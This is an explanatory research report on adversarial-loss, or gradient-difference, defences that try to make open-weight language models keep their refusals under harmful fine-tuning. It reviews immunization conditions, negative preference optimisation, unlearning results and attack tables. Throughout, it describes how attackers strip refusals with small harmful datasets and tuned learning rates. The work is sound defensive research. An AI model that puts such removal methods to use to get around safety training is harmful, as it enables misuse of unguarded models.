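# Adversarial-loss defences against fine-tuning attacks on language models, and why their safety is superficial

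## Fine-tuning attacks and what a defence must achieve

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, so that anyone can download the model, run it unsupervised and train it further. Before publishing such an open-weight model, developers normally train it to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or weapons. Brief further training, called fine-tuning, can remove those refusals.

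Researchers have looked for ways to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. One defence trains the model, before release, to be bad at predicting harmful text while staying good at predicting harmless text. The training objective that combines these two aims is called the adversarial loss. Whether this defence works depends on how language models learn, what an attacker can do with the weights, and what counts as a successful defence.

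### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses a huge body of text to adjust the model's weights so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities.

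Cross-entropy loss measures the error. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a user asks a safety-trained model how to break into a car. The model gives probability 0.90 to "I", the start of "I cannot help with that", and 0.01 to "First", the start of a set of instructions. If the refusal is the correct answer, the loss on that token is −ln 0.90, about 0.11. If the instructions are the correct answer, it is −ln 0.01, about 4.61. Say the next two tokens of the instructions get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss on the three tokens together is the average, 1.84. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, with θ standing for the weights:

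L(θ; x, y) = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss, −ln p, is zero when the model is certain of the right token and grows without limit as p approaches zero. This lack of an upper bound matters for any defence that raises the loss on harmful text.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, the computer calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights a little in that direction. Each such update is called a step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

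### From embeddings to the language-model head

The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result into a new list of the same length. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in many experiments on this subject, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. The numbers that a text produces at a given layer are its representation at that layer. A matrix called the language-model head turns the final layer's representation into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

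Under softmax, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. In the car example, the probabilities 0.90 and 0.01 correspond to a score gap of ln 90, or about 4.5 points. If fine-tuning reverses that gap, the answer starts with "First".

Cross-entropy loss depends only on these final probabilities. Two models can have the same loss on a harmful answer even if one carries all the relevant information in its middle layers and the other carries none there. An objective built only from cross-entropy therefore does not specify which layers must change, and a change close to the head may be enough to meet it.

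### What refusal training changes

A pre-trained model continues text and has no particular habit of refusing harmful requests. Developers add this habit through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards answers people prefer. Both methods change how the model responds to harmful requests, but they aren't designed to delete what it learned in pre-training.

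There is some evidence, reviewed in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), that harmful knowledge remains in a model after safety training. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the components of GPT-2-medium that promote toxic text survived safety training. The training had only shifted the model's activations away from those components, and shifting them back restored the toxicity. Wei and colleagues (2024) identified the neurons that contribute uniquely to safe behaviour and found that removing even 1% of them could bring back full compliance with harmful instructions. Freezing those neurons during fine-tuning did not stop an attack. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) write that safety mechanisms "displace rather than replace harmful capabilities". GPT-2-medium is tiny by current standards, so the finding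 about toxicity may not apply to larger models. The ease of undoing refusal training is better evidence that harmful knowledge remains.

### The harmful fine-tuning attack

The attacker collects a set D of pairs, each a harmful prompt x with an answer y that complies. Rosati and colleagues define the attack as a search for the weights that minimise the average prediction loss on those pairs:

θ* = argmin over θ of the average of L(θ; x, y) for (x, y) in D

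The search starts from the released weights and runs for as many steps as the attacker's budget allows. In the car example, each step raises the probability of "First". When that probability reaches 0.60, the loss on the token has fallen from 4.61 to 0.51. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts minimises the same loss function with the same software, and only the data differ.

The first demonstrations date from late 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then gave the model 330 new harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the answers were. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0% respectively. The ten-example attack took five gradient steps. Fine-tuning without bad intent also raised the rate,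 from 0.3% to 16.1% after one epoch on Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, got similar results on eight models from five organisations with 100 question-and-answer pairs and about an hour on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 wrote the questions and an older OpenAI model wrote the answers, so the data cost almost nothing. The models also complied with test questions from categories absent from the training pairs, such as malware and hate speech, and they could still answer ordinary questions. With so few pairs, the training more plausibly brought out abilities the models already had than taught them new ones.

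Newer models remain vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of them with published defences built in. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they comply. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger models were also vulnerable. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B's to 0.86.

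People also remove models' safeguards outside laboratories. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and got 267 results. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags that mark the removal of safeguards. The two counts use different search terms, and some of the later models were made by editing the weights directly rather than by fine-tuning, so comparing the counts gives only a rough guide to growth.

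### Who controls what

The threat model for open weights, meaning what each side can do, favours the attacker. The defender acts only once, before release. After that, the attacker chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights to train, and can also rewrite the loss function or the architecture. The attacker doesn't need stealth, because nobody monitors the training. Rosati and colleagues put only one real limit on the attacker, a budget too small to train a comparable model from scratch. They assume that enough harmful data is available.

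A defender cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs do not help, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release.

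In the same framework, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI note that the largest open-weight models take a lot of hardware and skill to fine-tune, which keeps most people from attacking them directly. They add that a capable team can still strip the safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download. A defence that stops amateurs but not one well-equipped group therefore gives little protection.

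Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test the model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

In hosted fine-tuning, by contrast, the provider keeps the weights, trains the model on a dataset the customer uploads, and sells access to the result. On OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting Qi and colleagues could control was the number of epochs. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for under $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate on their measure from 1.8% to 88.8%. But a provider can mix refusals into the customer's data. When the same researchers added 100 refusals to a 100-example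 attack, the rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. A provider can also screen the data, test the finished model or close the account.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer act during or after fine-tuning, so the defence must be applied beforehand, as the adversarial loss is.

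### The four immunization conditions

Early proposed defences were hard to compare because nobody had defined success. Rosati and colleagues tried to define it with four "immunization conditions", one of them optional.

The first requirement is *resistance*. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness h, such as a classifier's score on the model's answers, and a threshold φ that h must not exceed. A natural choice for φ is the score of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. Resistance is strong if h never exceeds φ, however many training steps the attacker takes, and weak if h eventually exceeds φ but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Rosati and colleagues also mention a looser standard, which requires only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended one after a successful attack, but they do not think that should count as an actual defence.

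For models that people can freely modify, weak resistance is probably the most a defence can achieve. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make the process laborious. They note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps. That is a big improvement on five steps, but it may still be a small obstacle, because they estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

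The number of training steps is also an awkward measure of an attack, since a higher learning rate can change the model as much in fewer steps. Rosati and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test a wide range of learning rates, from those too low to teach the model anything up to those high enough to wreck it. They also ask for attacks designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

Resistance is easy to achieve if the model does not have to be useful. Suppose a developer sets every weight of a Llama model to zero and publishes the file. Every representation is then zero, so the model gives every token the same probability and is useless. The gradient is also zero for every weight, so gradient descent never changes the weights, however many harmful pairs the attacker uses. The attacker could replace the zeros with random numbers, but that would mean training from scratch, which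 the budget rules out. Judged on resistance alone, this is a perfect defence of the strong kind.

*Stability* excludes it. The defended model must do about as well as the original on harmless reference tasks, and Rosati and colleagues add that it must not become easier to manipulate through cleverly worded prompts. Real defences fail this condition in milder ways. TAR, for example, simulates attacks during training. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, its published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from incorrect answers.

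*Generalization* is necessary because the defender never sees the attacker's data. In the in-domain case, the defender and attacker use different samples of the same kind of text, such as two separate sets of toxic comments. In the cross-domain case, they use different kinds of text. For example, the defender trains on toxic comments and the attacker on answers to questions about crime. An intermediate test leaves one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's data and uses it for the attack. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain protection is realistic.

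*Trainability*, the optional condition, requires that harmless fine-tuning still work on the defended model, reaching about the same performance in about the same number of steps. A model that fails this condition could still be well protected. But most people who download open weights want to adapt them, and a defence that prevents this gives them an innocent reason to try to remove it. Trainability is also in tension with resistance. Rosati and colleagues raise the possibility that only models which cannot learn anything new, for instance because their weights are encrypted, can have strong resistance. The law firm and the attacker run the same algorithm on the same weights, so a defence that meets all four conditions has to slow gradient descent on harmful text without affecting it on any other text.

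## The adversarial loss and how it differs from similar methods

A defender has no simple way to make a model learn slowly from one kind of text. The adversarial loss instead trains the model to be bad at predicting harmful answers when it is released, which is easier to measure than learning speed. Defenders hope that a model with a higher starting loss on those answers will need more training steps before it writes them. Rosati and colleagues derive this expectation from a theory of how networks move from one task to another.

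### The objective

The definition in *Representation Noising* uses two datasets, one of harmful questions with answers that comply and one of harmless examples. With L(θ; x, y) again standing for the average prediction loss on an answer, it reads:

ℓ_stability = average of L(θ; x, y) over the harmless pairs

ℓ_ascent = average of L(θ; x, y) over the harmful pairs

L_adversarial = ℓ_stability − β · ℓ_ascent

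Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise L_adversarial. The stability term falls when the model predicts the harmless answers better. The ascent term has a minus sign, so the total also falls when the model predicts the harmful answers worse. The defender chooses β, a positive number that sets how much the harmful loss counts relative to the harmless loss. At β = 0.1, raising the harmful loss by 1 offsets a rise of 0.1 in the harmless loss.

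The harmful pairs come from BeaverTails, a public collection of about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. Rosati and colleagues kept the unsafe questions with unsafe answers. They had Llama-2-7b-Chat write a new reply to each question and used a classifier to check that the reply was safe. This left 18,106 examples, and they used 10,000 of these in their main experiments. Each question appears twice, once with an answer that complies and once with a refusal or an explanation of why complying would be wrong.

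"Harmless" here refers only to the refusals of harmful questions that the stability term covers. The term directly protects the model's habit of refusing, but the model's other abilities, such as writing recipes, translating and coding, survive only if the training happens not to disturb them.

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights as follows:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇ℓ_stability + η · β · ∇ℓ_ascent

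Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest. The middle term is an ordinary training step on the refusals. The last term is the attacker's training step in reverse, scaled by β.

### One batch, with invented numbers

A batch might contain two questions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The first is the question about breaking into a car, where the harmful answer had a loss of 1.84. If its refusal has a loss of 0.20, and the second question has losses of 0.30 on the refusal and 2.16 on the harmful answer, the stability term is the average refusal loss, 0.25, and the ascent term is the average harmful-answer loss, 2.00. With β = 0.1, the total is 0.25 − 0.1 × 2.00 = 0.05.

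The table follows this batch through training. All the numbers are made up. The last column replaces the harmful loss with its natural logarithm.

| Moment | Loss on refusals | Loss on harmful answers | Total, β = 0.1 | Total with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| After one step | 0.26 | 2.40 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Much later | 1.00 | 12.00 | −0.20 | 0.75 |

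The first step does what the defender wants: the harmful answers become clearly less likely, the refusals hardly change, and the total drops. By the last row, the model is much worse at refusing, with the typical probability of the correct next token in a refusal down from about 0.78 to 0.37. The total without the logarithm is still at its lowest there, because the gain on the harmful answers outweighs the damage to the refusals.

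### Why the ascent term needs a counterweight

In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so training slows down as p approaches one. The ascent term reverses this gradient and lowers p, so the gradient grows instead of shrinking. When "First" has a probability of 0.01, the gradient on its score has size 0.99β. At a probability of one in a million, the size is almost β, even though the model now almost never starts its answer with "First". The loss on the token has meanwhile risen from 4.61 to 13.8, and it has no upper limit.

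Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace what they call catastrophic collapse to this constant push. They prove that in a simple classifier, under some conditions on the data, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. In a language model, the same drift can ruin the model's output on unrelated topics. Instructions for breaking into a car consist mostly of ordinary words in ordinary grammar, and the ascent term makes those words less likely too, by changing weights that the model also uses to write harmless sentences.

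A defender can choose a small β or stop early, but neither changes the shape of the objective. Rosati and colleagues report that the ascent term can grow large enough to dominate the total, and their implementation therefore takes its logarithm:

ℓ_stability − β · ln ℓ_ascent

The gradient of ln ℓ_ascent is the gradient of ℓ_ascent divided by ℓ_ascent, so the logarithm halves the gradient when the harmful loss is 2 and cuts it to a twelfth when the loss is 12. In the table, the first step still lowers the total, but the later collapse now raises it, so gradient descent would not make that change. The logarithm has no upper bound either, so it slows the runaway growth but doesn't rule it out.

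*Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) describes a closely related method that divides each of the two losses by its own size. The divisors must be treated as constants when computing the gradient, because otherwise the gradient would be zero. This gives the same update as taking the logarithm of both losses.

Rosati and colleagues describe the logarithm as part of RepNoise, their proposed defence, which adds a term that pushes harmful representations towards random noise. They do not say whether the plain adversarial loss in their comparisons also uses the logarithm. The weight on the ascent term is also unclear, because their formula uses β for this weight and α for the weight on the noise term, while their pseudocode swaps them. The reported settings for RepNoise are α = 1 and β = 0.001, so its ascent weight was either 0.001 or 1. Anyone reproducing the results should try both.

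### Masking the shared question

The formula above computes the loss only on the answer's tokens. If an implementation also computes it on the question, the stability and ascent terms conflict, because both texts in a pair start with the same question. The stability term trains the model to predict the question, while the ascent term trains it not to.

RepNoise avoids this by masking the tokens common to both texts out of the ascent and noise terms. In the car example, the ascent term applies only from "First" onwards, after the question. A model has to understand a harmful question to refuse it properly, so degrading that understanding would work against the defence.

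To test the mask, Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise without it and ran six attacks of different strengths. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. With the mask, no score exceeded 0.13. Without it, three scores were around 0.7 and the other three were below 0.1. This suggests that removing the mask made the defence erratic, which fits their explanation of contradictory gradients. The argument for masking is sound, but this experiment adds only a little to it, because RepNoise is erratic even with the mask. Changing only the random seed moved the masked version's score under one of these attacks from about 0.1 to above 0.7.

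### From a demonstration to a baseline

Rosati and colleagues presented the objective as a defence against harmful fine-tuning in February 2024, in an appendix to the first version of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The formula was not new. They called it "a simple adversarial loss", gave it a weight of 0.1, and used it as an example defence to show how to measure the four immunization conditions.

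In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues took 300 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, had Llama-2-7b-Chat generate refusals to the same questions, and read the refusals to make sure they were genuine. They trained the model on the adversarial loss for one epoch, then attacked it for one epoch (75 steps at four examples per batch). GPT-4 graded answers to 80 held-out questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). After the attack, the defended model averaged 1.22, the same as the original model before any attack.

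This satisfies the resistance condition for 75 steps, but only because the model stops giving coherent answers, and gibberish gets a low harmfulness grade. Before the attack, the defended model refused normally when asked about clogging someone's toilet. After 25 steps of harmful training it gave no answer, and after 50 it produced strings of unconnected words. The model also failed to learn a harmless task, converting descriptions of video games into structured data, so it did not meet the trainability condition. Its loss on a sample of general web text had stayed about the same after the defence, so a developer who checked only that number before release would have missed the problem.

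Rosati and colleagues presented the experiment as a demonstration, not as a proposal for a working defence. A later version of the paper is more negative. It describes the defence as "self-destructing" and, noting how much the results depend on the learning rate, concludes that the adversarial loss is not a viable baseline for future benchmarks. (That version also misprints the formula, with harmful pairs in both terms. Taken literally, it would describe harmful fine-tuning at a reduced strength. The text beside it describes the intended objective.)

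*Representation Noising*, released in May 2024, uses the adversarial loss as one of its baselines and as a component of its own method, RepNoise, which adds a noise term. The baseline is now trained on thousands of pairs and faces stronger attacks. Comparing it with RepNoise helps show whether the noise term improves the defence, but RepNoise also computes its ascent term at every layer, which could explain some of the difference.

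### Ascent alone, refusal training and adversarial training

*Representation Noising* also tests each half of the adversarial loss as a separate baseline. One of these, gradient ascent alone, drops the stability term and only raises the loss on harmful answers. This makes harmful answers unlikely, but it doesn't specify what should replace them or preserve the model's refusals. On BeaverTails questions, the model trained this way scored 0.24 for harmfulness before any attack, compared with 0.05 for both the original model and the one trained on the full adversarial loss. Gradient ascent alone does not always make a model worse, however. On a second task, continuing toxic text, it lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.05.

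Setting β to zero leaves only refusal training. In the comparison, this means further fine-tuning on refusals to 10,000 BeaverTails questions. Refusal training also makes harmful answers less likely, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of "I" usually lowers that of "First". But the effect is concentrated at the start of the answer. Refusal examples contain no continuations of "First", so they don't directly train the model's predictions there. The ascent term includes every token of the harmful answer, each predicted from the harmful tokens before it. In theory, this is the main advantage of the adversarial loss over more safety training.

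Because of its name, the adversarial loss is easily confused with adversarial training, an older and better-known technique. In adversarial training, the defender searches for altered inputs that make the model misbehave, such as a harmful question followed by a strange string of characters, and trains the model to behave well on them. The attacker changes the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The adversarial loss involves no search for altered prompts and is meant to defend against an attacker who changes the weights. The first version of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* adds to the confusion by calling its demonstration "adversarial training" when it discusses the results.

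Look-ahead defences target the same attacker as adversarial-loss defences, but they simulate some steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and optimise the loss at the resulting weights. The adversarial loss measures harmful loss only at the current weights. Suppose two models both have a harmful loss of 12, and ten steps of fine-tuning bring one down to 2 while the other stays near 12. The adversarial loss gives both models the same score on harmful text, while a look-ahead objective can score them differently.

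### The same formula in unlearning

Researchers who work on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, use the same objective under the name gradient difference, or GradDiff. They call the text to remove the forget set and the text to preserve the retain set. A month before Rosati and colleagues' demonstration, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wrote it as:

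L_diff = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

This objective is the adversarial loss with β = 1, the harmful pairs as the forget set and the harmless pairs as the retain set. Other values of β only change the balance between forgetting and retaining. Given the same data, weights and settings, the two methods would produce the same model. Unlearning researchers' findings about training with this objective are therefore also evidence about the adversarial loss.

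*TOFU* is a benchmark built on 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers generated by GPT-4. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this fine-tuning, so a second model trained without the forget set can serve as the standard for perfect forgetting. Gradient difference, which includes a retain set, did better than gradient ascent alone. But across the four methods they tried, models often began to produce gibberish after only two epochs of unlearning, even with access to retain data.

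The damage was also worse on topics closer to what the model was made to forget. When gradient difference was used to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the fictitious authors, its answers about the other fictitious authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about general world facts hardly changed. For a safety defence, the closely related topics would be legitimate questions about locks, medicines or computer security. If the pattern carries over, a broad benchmark could miss most of the damage.

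Zhang and colleagues then tracked forgetting at each step of gradient ascent combined with a retain loss on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model used in the safety experiments. They tested statistically whether the model's answers differed from those of a model that never saw the forget set, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, the p-value peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it never reached 0.05. They note that stopping at the peak is difficult in practice because its timing varies from case to case. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) likewise attributes the significant loss of general ability under gradient difference to its ascent term.

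The comparison with *TOFU* is weaker in other respects. The model learned the facts in *TOFU* through five epochs of fine-tuning, and unlearning later raises the loss on that same text. Harmful abilities come from pre-training on a vast amount of other text, so raising the loss on 10,000 BeaverTails answers does not reverse the training that created them. Behaviour also generalises in a way that separate facts do not. Relearning one invented author's birthplace does not reveal another's, whereas Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models complied with kinds of harmful request that were absent from the 100 training pairs. An attacker may therefore need much less data to turn off a general habit of refusing than to recover separate facts.

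The retain sets also differ. In unlearning, the retain set usually contains different questions from the forget set, so the model can separate the two by subject. In the safety version, both sets contain the same questions and only the answers differ, so the easiest change may be to switch from the opening of one answer to the opening of the other, which is roughly what refusal training already did.

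Finally, unlearning research and safety defence define success differently. Maini and colleagues credit gradient difference to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), but in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* Liu, Liu and Stone argue against making a model predict removed data as wrongly as possible. Unusually bad predictions reveal that the model once learned the data, which defeats the purpose if the goal is privacy. Their method instead keeps extra copies of the model so that it can remove a task exactly. A safety defender doesn't need to hide what the model once learned, and wants an abnormally high loss on harmful text. A poor forgetting score in *TOFU* is therefore not in itself a bad sign for a defence, though gibberish and lost abilities are bad signs in both fields.

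### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to replace the ascent term with one that cannot grow without limit. They derived it from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which here are the ones to suppress.

Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a whole unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start r is 1, and it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The loss to minimise is:

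ℓ_NPO = (2/k) · average of ln(1 + rᵏ)

The positive constant k controls how soon the push fades. (Zhang and colleagues call it β, but this report already uses that letter.) With k = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and cannot fall below zero, so it can lower the total by at most 1.39. Its gradient is that of plain gradient ascent multiplied by 2rᵏ/(1 + rᵏ). This factor starts at 1, and with k = 1 it falls to 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely and 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. As k approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent.

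The choice of k matters a lot for long answers, because r is calculated over the whole answer. If the average per-token loss on a 100-token answer rises by 0.1, r falls to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The push then almost vanishes with k = 1 but keeps about half its original strength with k = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves the weights only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps in the same simple classifier where ascent moves them at a constant speed. Of the methods they tested, only NPO with a retain loss passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 10% of the fictitious authors while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse.

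Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses both NPO and gradient ascent as baselines, each paired with a retain loss. In one set of its *TOFU* results, NPO preserved more knowledge of the retained authors, with a word-overlap score of 87.0 against 81.9 for ascent. It also forgot slightly less, scoring 45.2 on the forgotten authors against 41.8 for ascent, where lower is better.

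Losses other than NPO can also make the push fade. *EvoMU* (2026) describes an automated search for unlearning losses and reports one for the 10% task that uses r directly. Minimising r on the forget set gives a push proportional to r, so the push disappears as the answer becomes unlikely. According to the paper, simpler linear penalties can need large weights, which increase the damage to everything else.

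A bounded term should make the stability condition easier for a defender to meet, because training no longer gains anything by making an already improbable answer even less likely. But it also stops adding distance between the released model and the harmful one, and that distance was the original reason for using ascent. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting, not resistance to an attacker who fine-tunes the model afterwards. Like cross-entropy, NPO depends only on the model's output probabilities, so a change close to the language-model head can satisfy it as well as a deeper change can.

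## How well the adversarial loss holds up under attack

Raising the loss on harmful answers protects a released model only if an attacker then needs more training to lower it again. The most direct test is in *Representation Noising*, where Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with and without the adversarial loss. Unlearning researchers, who call the same objective GradDiff, have since attacked models trained on it and counted the training steps the attacks needed.

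### Harmful questions from BeaverTails

In the main experiment, the attacker fine-tunes the model for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails pairs (about 125 or 1,250 steps at eight pairs per batch). Rosati and colleagues used learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, a range they found by trial. Lower rates did not make even the undefended model very harmful, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ often left models unable to write fluently. They also tried a version of Qi and colleagues' 100-example attack using BeaverTails pairs, but it barely changed the model's answers.

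The attacked model then answered 300 harmful questions that were not in the training data. A small classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the tables give the average. Rosati and colleagues trained this classifier on the human labels in BeaverTails, and it reached an F1 score of 0.87. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. As a check, they had a GPT-4 model grade some of the answers from 1 to 5. A classifier average of 0.05 corresponded to a grade of 1.23, and 0.73 to a grade of 4.27, so a score above 0.7 normally means the attack succeeded.

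| Attack | No defence | More refusal training | Ascent alone | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 pairs | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 pairs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 pairs | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 pairs | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 pairs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
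| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 pairs | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In the weakest attack, the adversarial loss halved the damage, with the score rising by 0.21 instead of 0.42. With ten times as much data at the same learning rate, the defended model scored 0.70 and the undefended one 0.74. With twice the learning rate and the original 1,000 pairs, the defended model scored 0.64 and the undefended one 0.73. In the other three attacks, the defended model scored slightly higher than the undefended one.

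Differences of 0.03 or 0.04 mean little here because the scores of individual answers varied widely. Their standard deviation was 0.32 for the undefended model after the strongest attack, so an average over 300 questions has a standard error of about 0.02. The adversarial loss therefore gave clear protection against one attack, a little against another, and none distinguishable from noise against the remaining four. If the threshold φ is the original model's score of 0.05, the defence fails against all six.

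The ascent term seems to help. After the weakest attack, the model with extra refusal training but no ascent term scored 0.75, well above the undefended model's 0.47. The extra refusal training alone therefore gave no protection, and it may have made the model easier to attack.

Ascent alone is harder to judge, because that model was already at 0.24 before the attack. With 1,000 pairs at the two higher rates, it ended up slightly less harmful than the model with the full adversarial loss. The stability term keeps the model refusing before an attack, but these results give little reason to think it also slows the attack.

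### How far to trust these scores

Rosati and colleagues trained the defended models on the same samples that the attacker later used, which they call the best case for a defender. The ascent term had therefore already raised the loss on the answers that the attacker trained on. A real defender would have to guess what the attacker's data looks like. When Rosati and colleagues gave RepNoise and its attacker separate samples from BeaverTails, the results hardly changed, but this may not be true of the adversarial loss.

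Other features of the experiment could have made the adversarial loss look worse than it is. All the scores come from a single random seed, and RepNoise's results varied greatly between seeds. The grid search Rosati and colleagues describe was for RepNoise, and covered learning rates, loss weights and numbers of epochs. RepNoise stayed at or below 0.13 in all six attacks, but some of the gap between the two defences could come from tuning.

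One ablation of RepNoise hints at what a stronger version of the adversarial loss could do. It removes the noise term, leaving a stability term and an ascent term that applies at every layer. This model scored 0.08 in the weakest attack. With 1,000 pairs at the highest rate, it scored 0.32, compared with 0.77 for the plain adversarial loss. With 10,000 pairs at that rate, it scored 0.71. So the details of the ascent term matter a good deal against small attacks, but this version failed against the largest one too.

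The classifier is also unreliable on broken text. Rosati and colleagues ran the same attacks on a randomly initialised network, which starts with no knowledge of language, and it scored between 0.46 and 0.86. Such a network can pick up the vocabulary of harmful answers without being able to give useful ones. The defended model's score of 0.77 therefore doesn't prove on its own that the model gives usable instructions. But after the strongest attack, it assigned harmful answers about the same probabilities as an attacked model that never had a defence, which suggests that the attack did restore its ability to give them.

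### Toxic continuations

The second test in *Representation Noising* covers a different harm, toxic text. The attacker fine-tunes the model on 351 toxic continuations for four epochs. The model then continues the opening of a toxic passage, and the Perspective API, a service for moderating online comments, rates the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Attack | No defence | Ascent alone | Adversarial loss |
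|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The adversarial loss looks like a perfect defence at the lowest learning rate but has no visible effect at twice that rate. An attacker can double the learning rate by changing one number in a configuration file.

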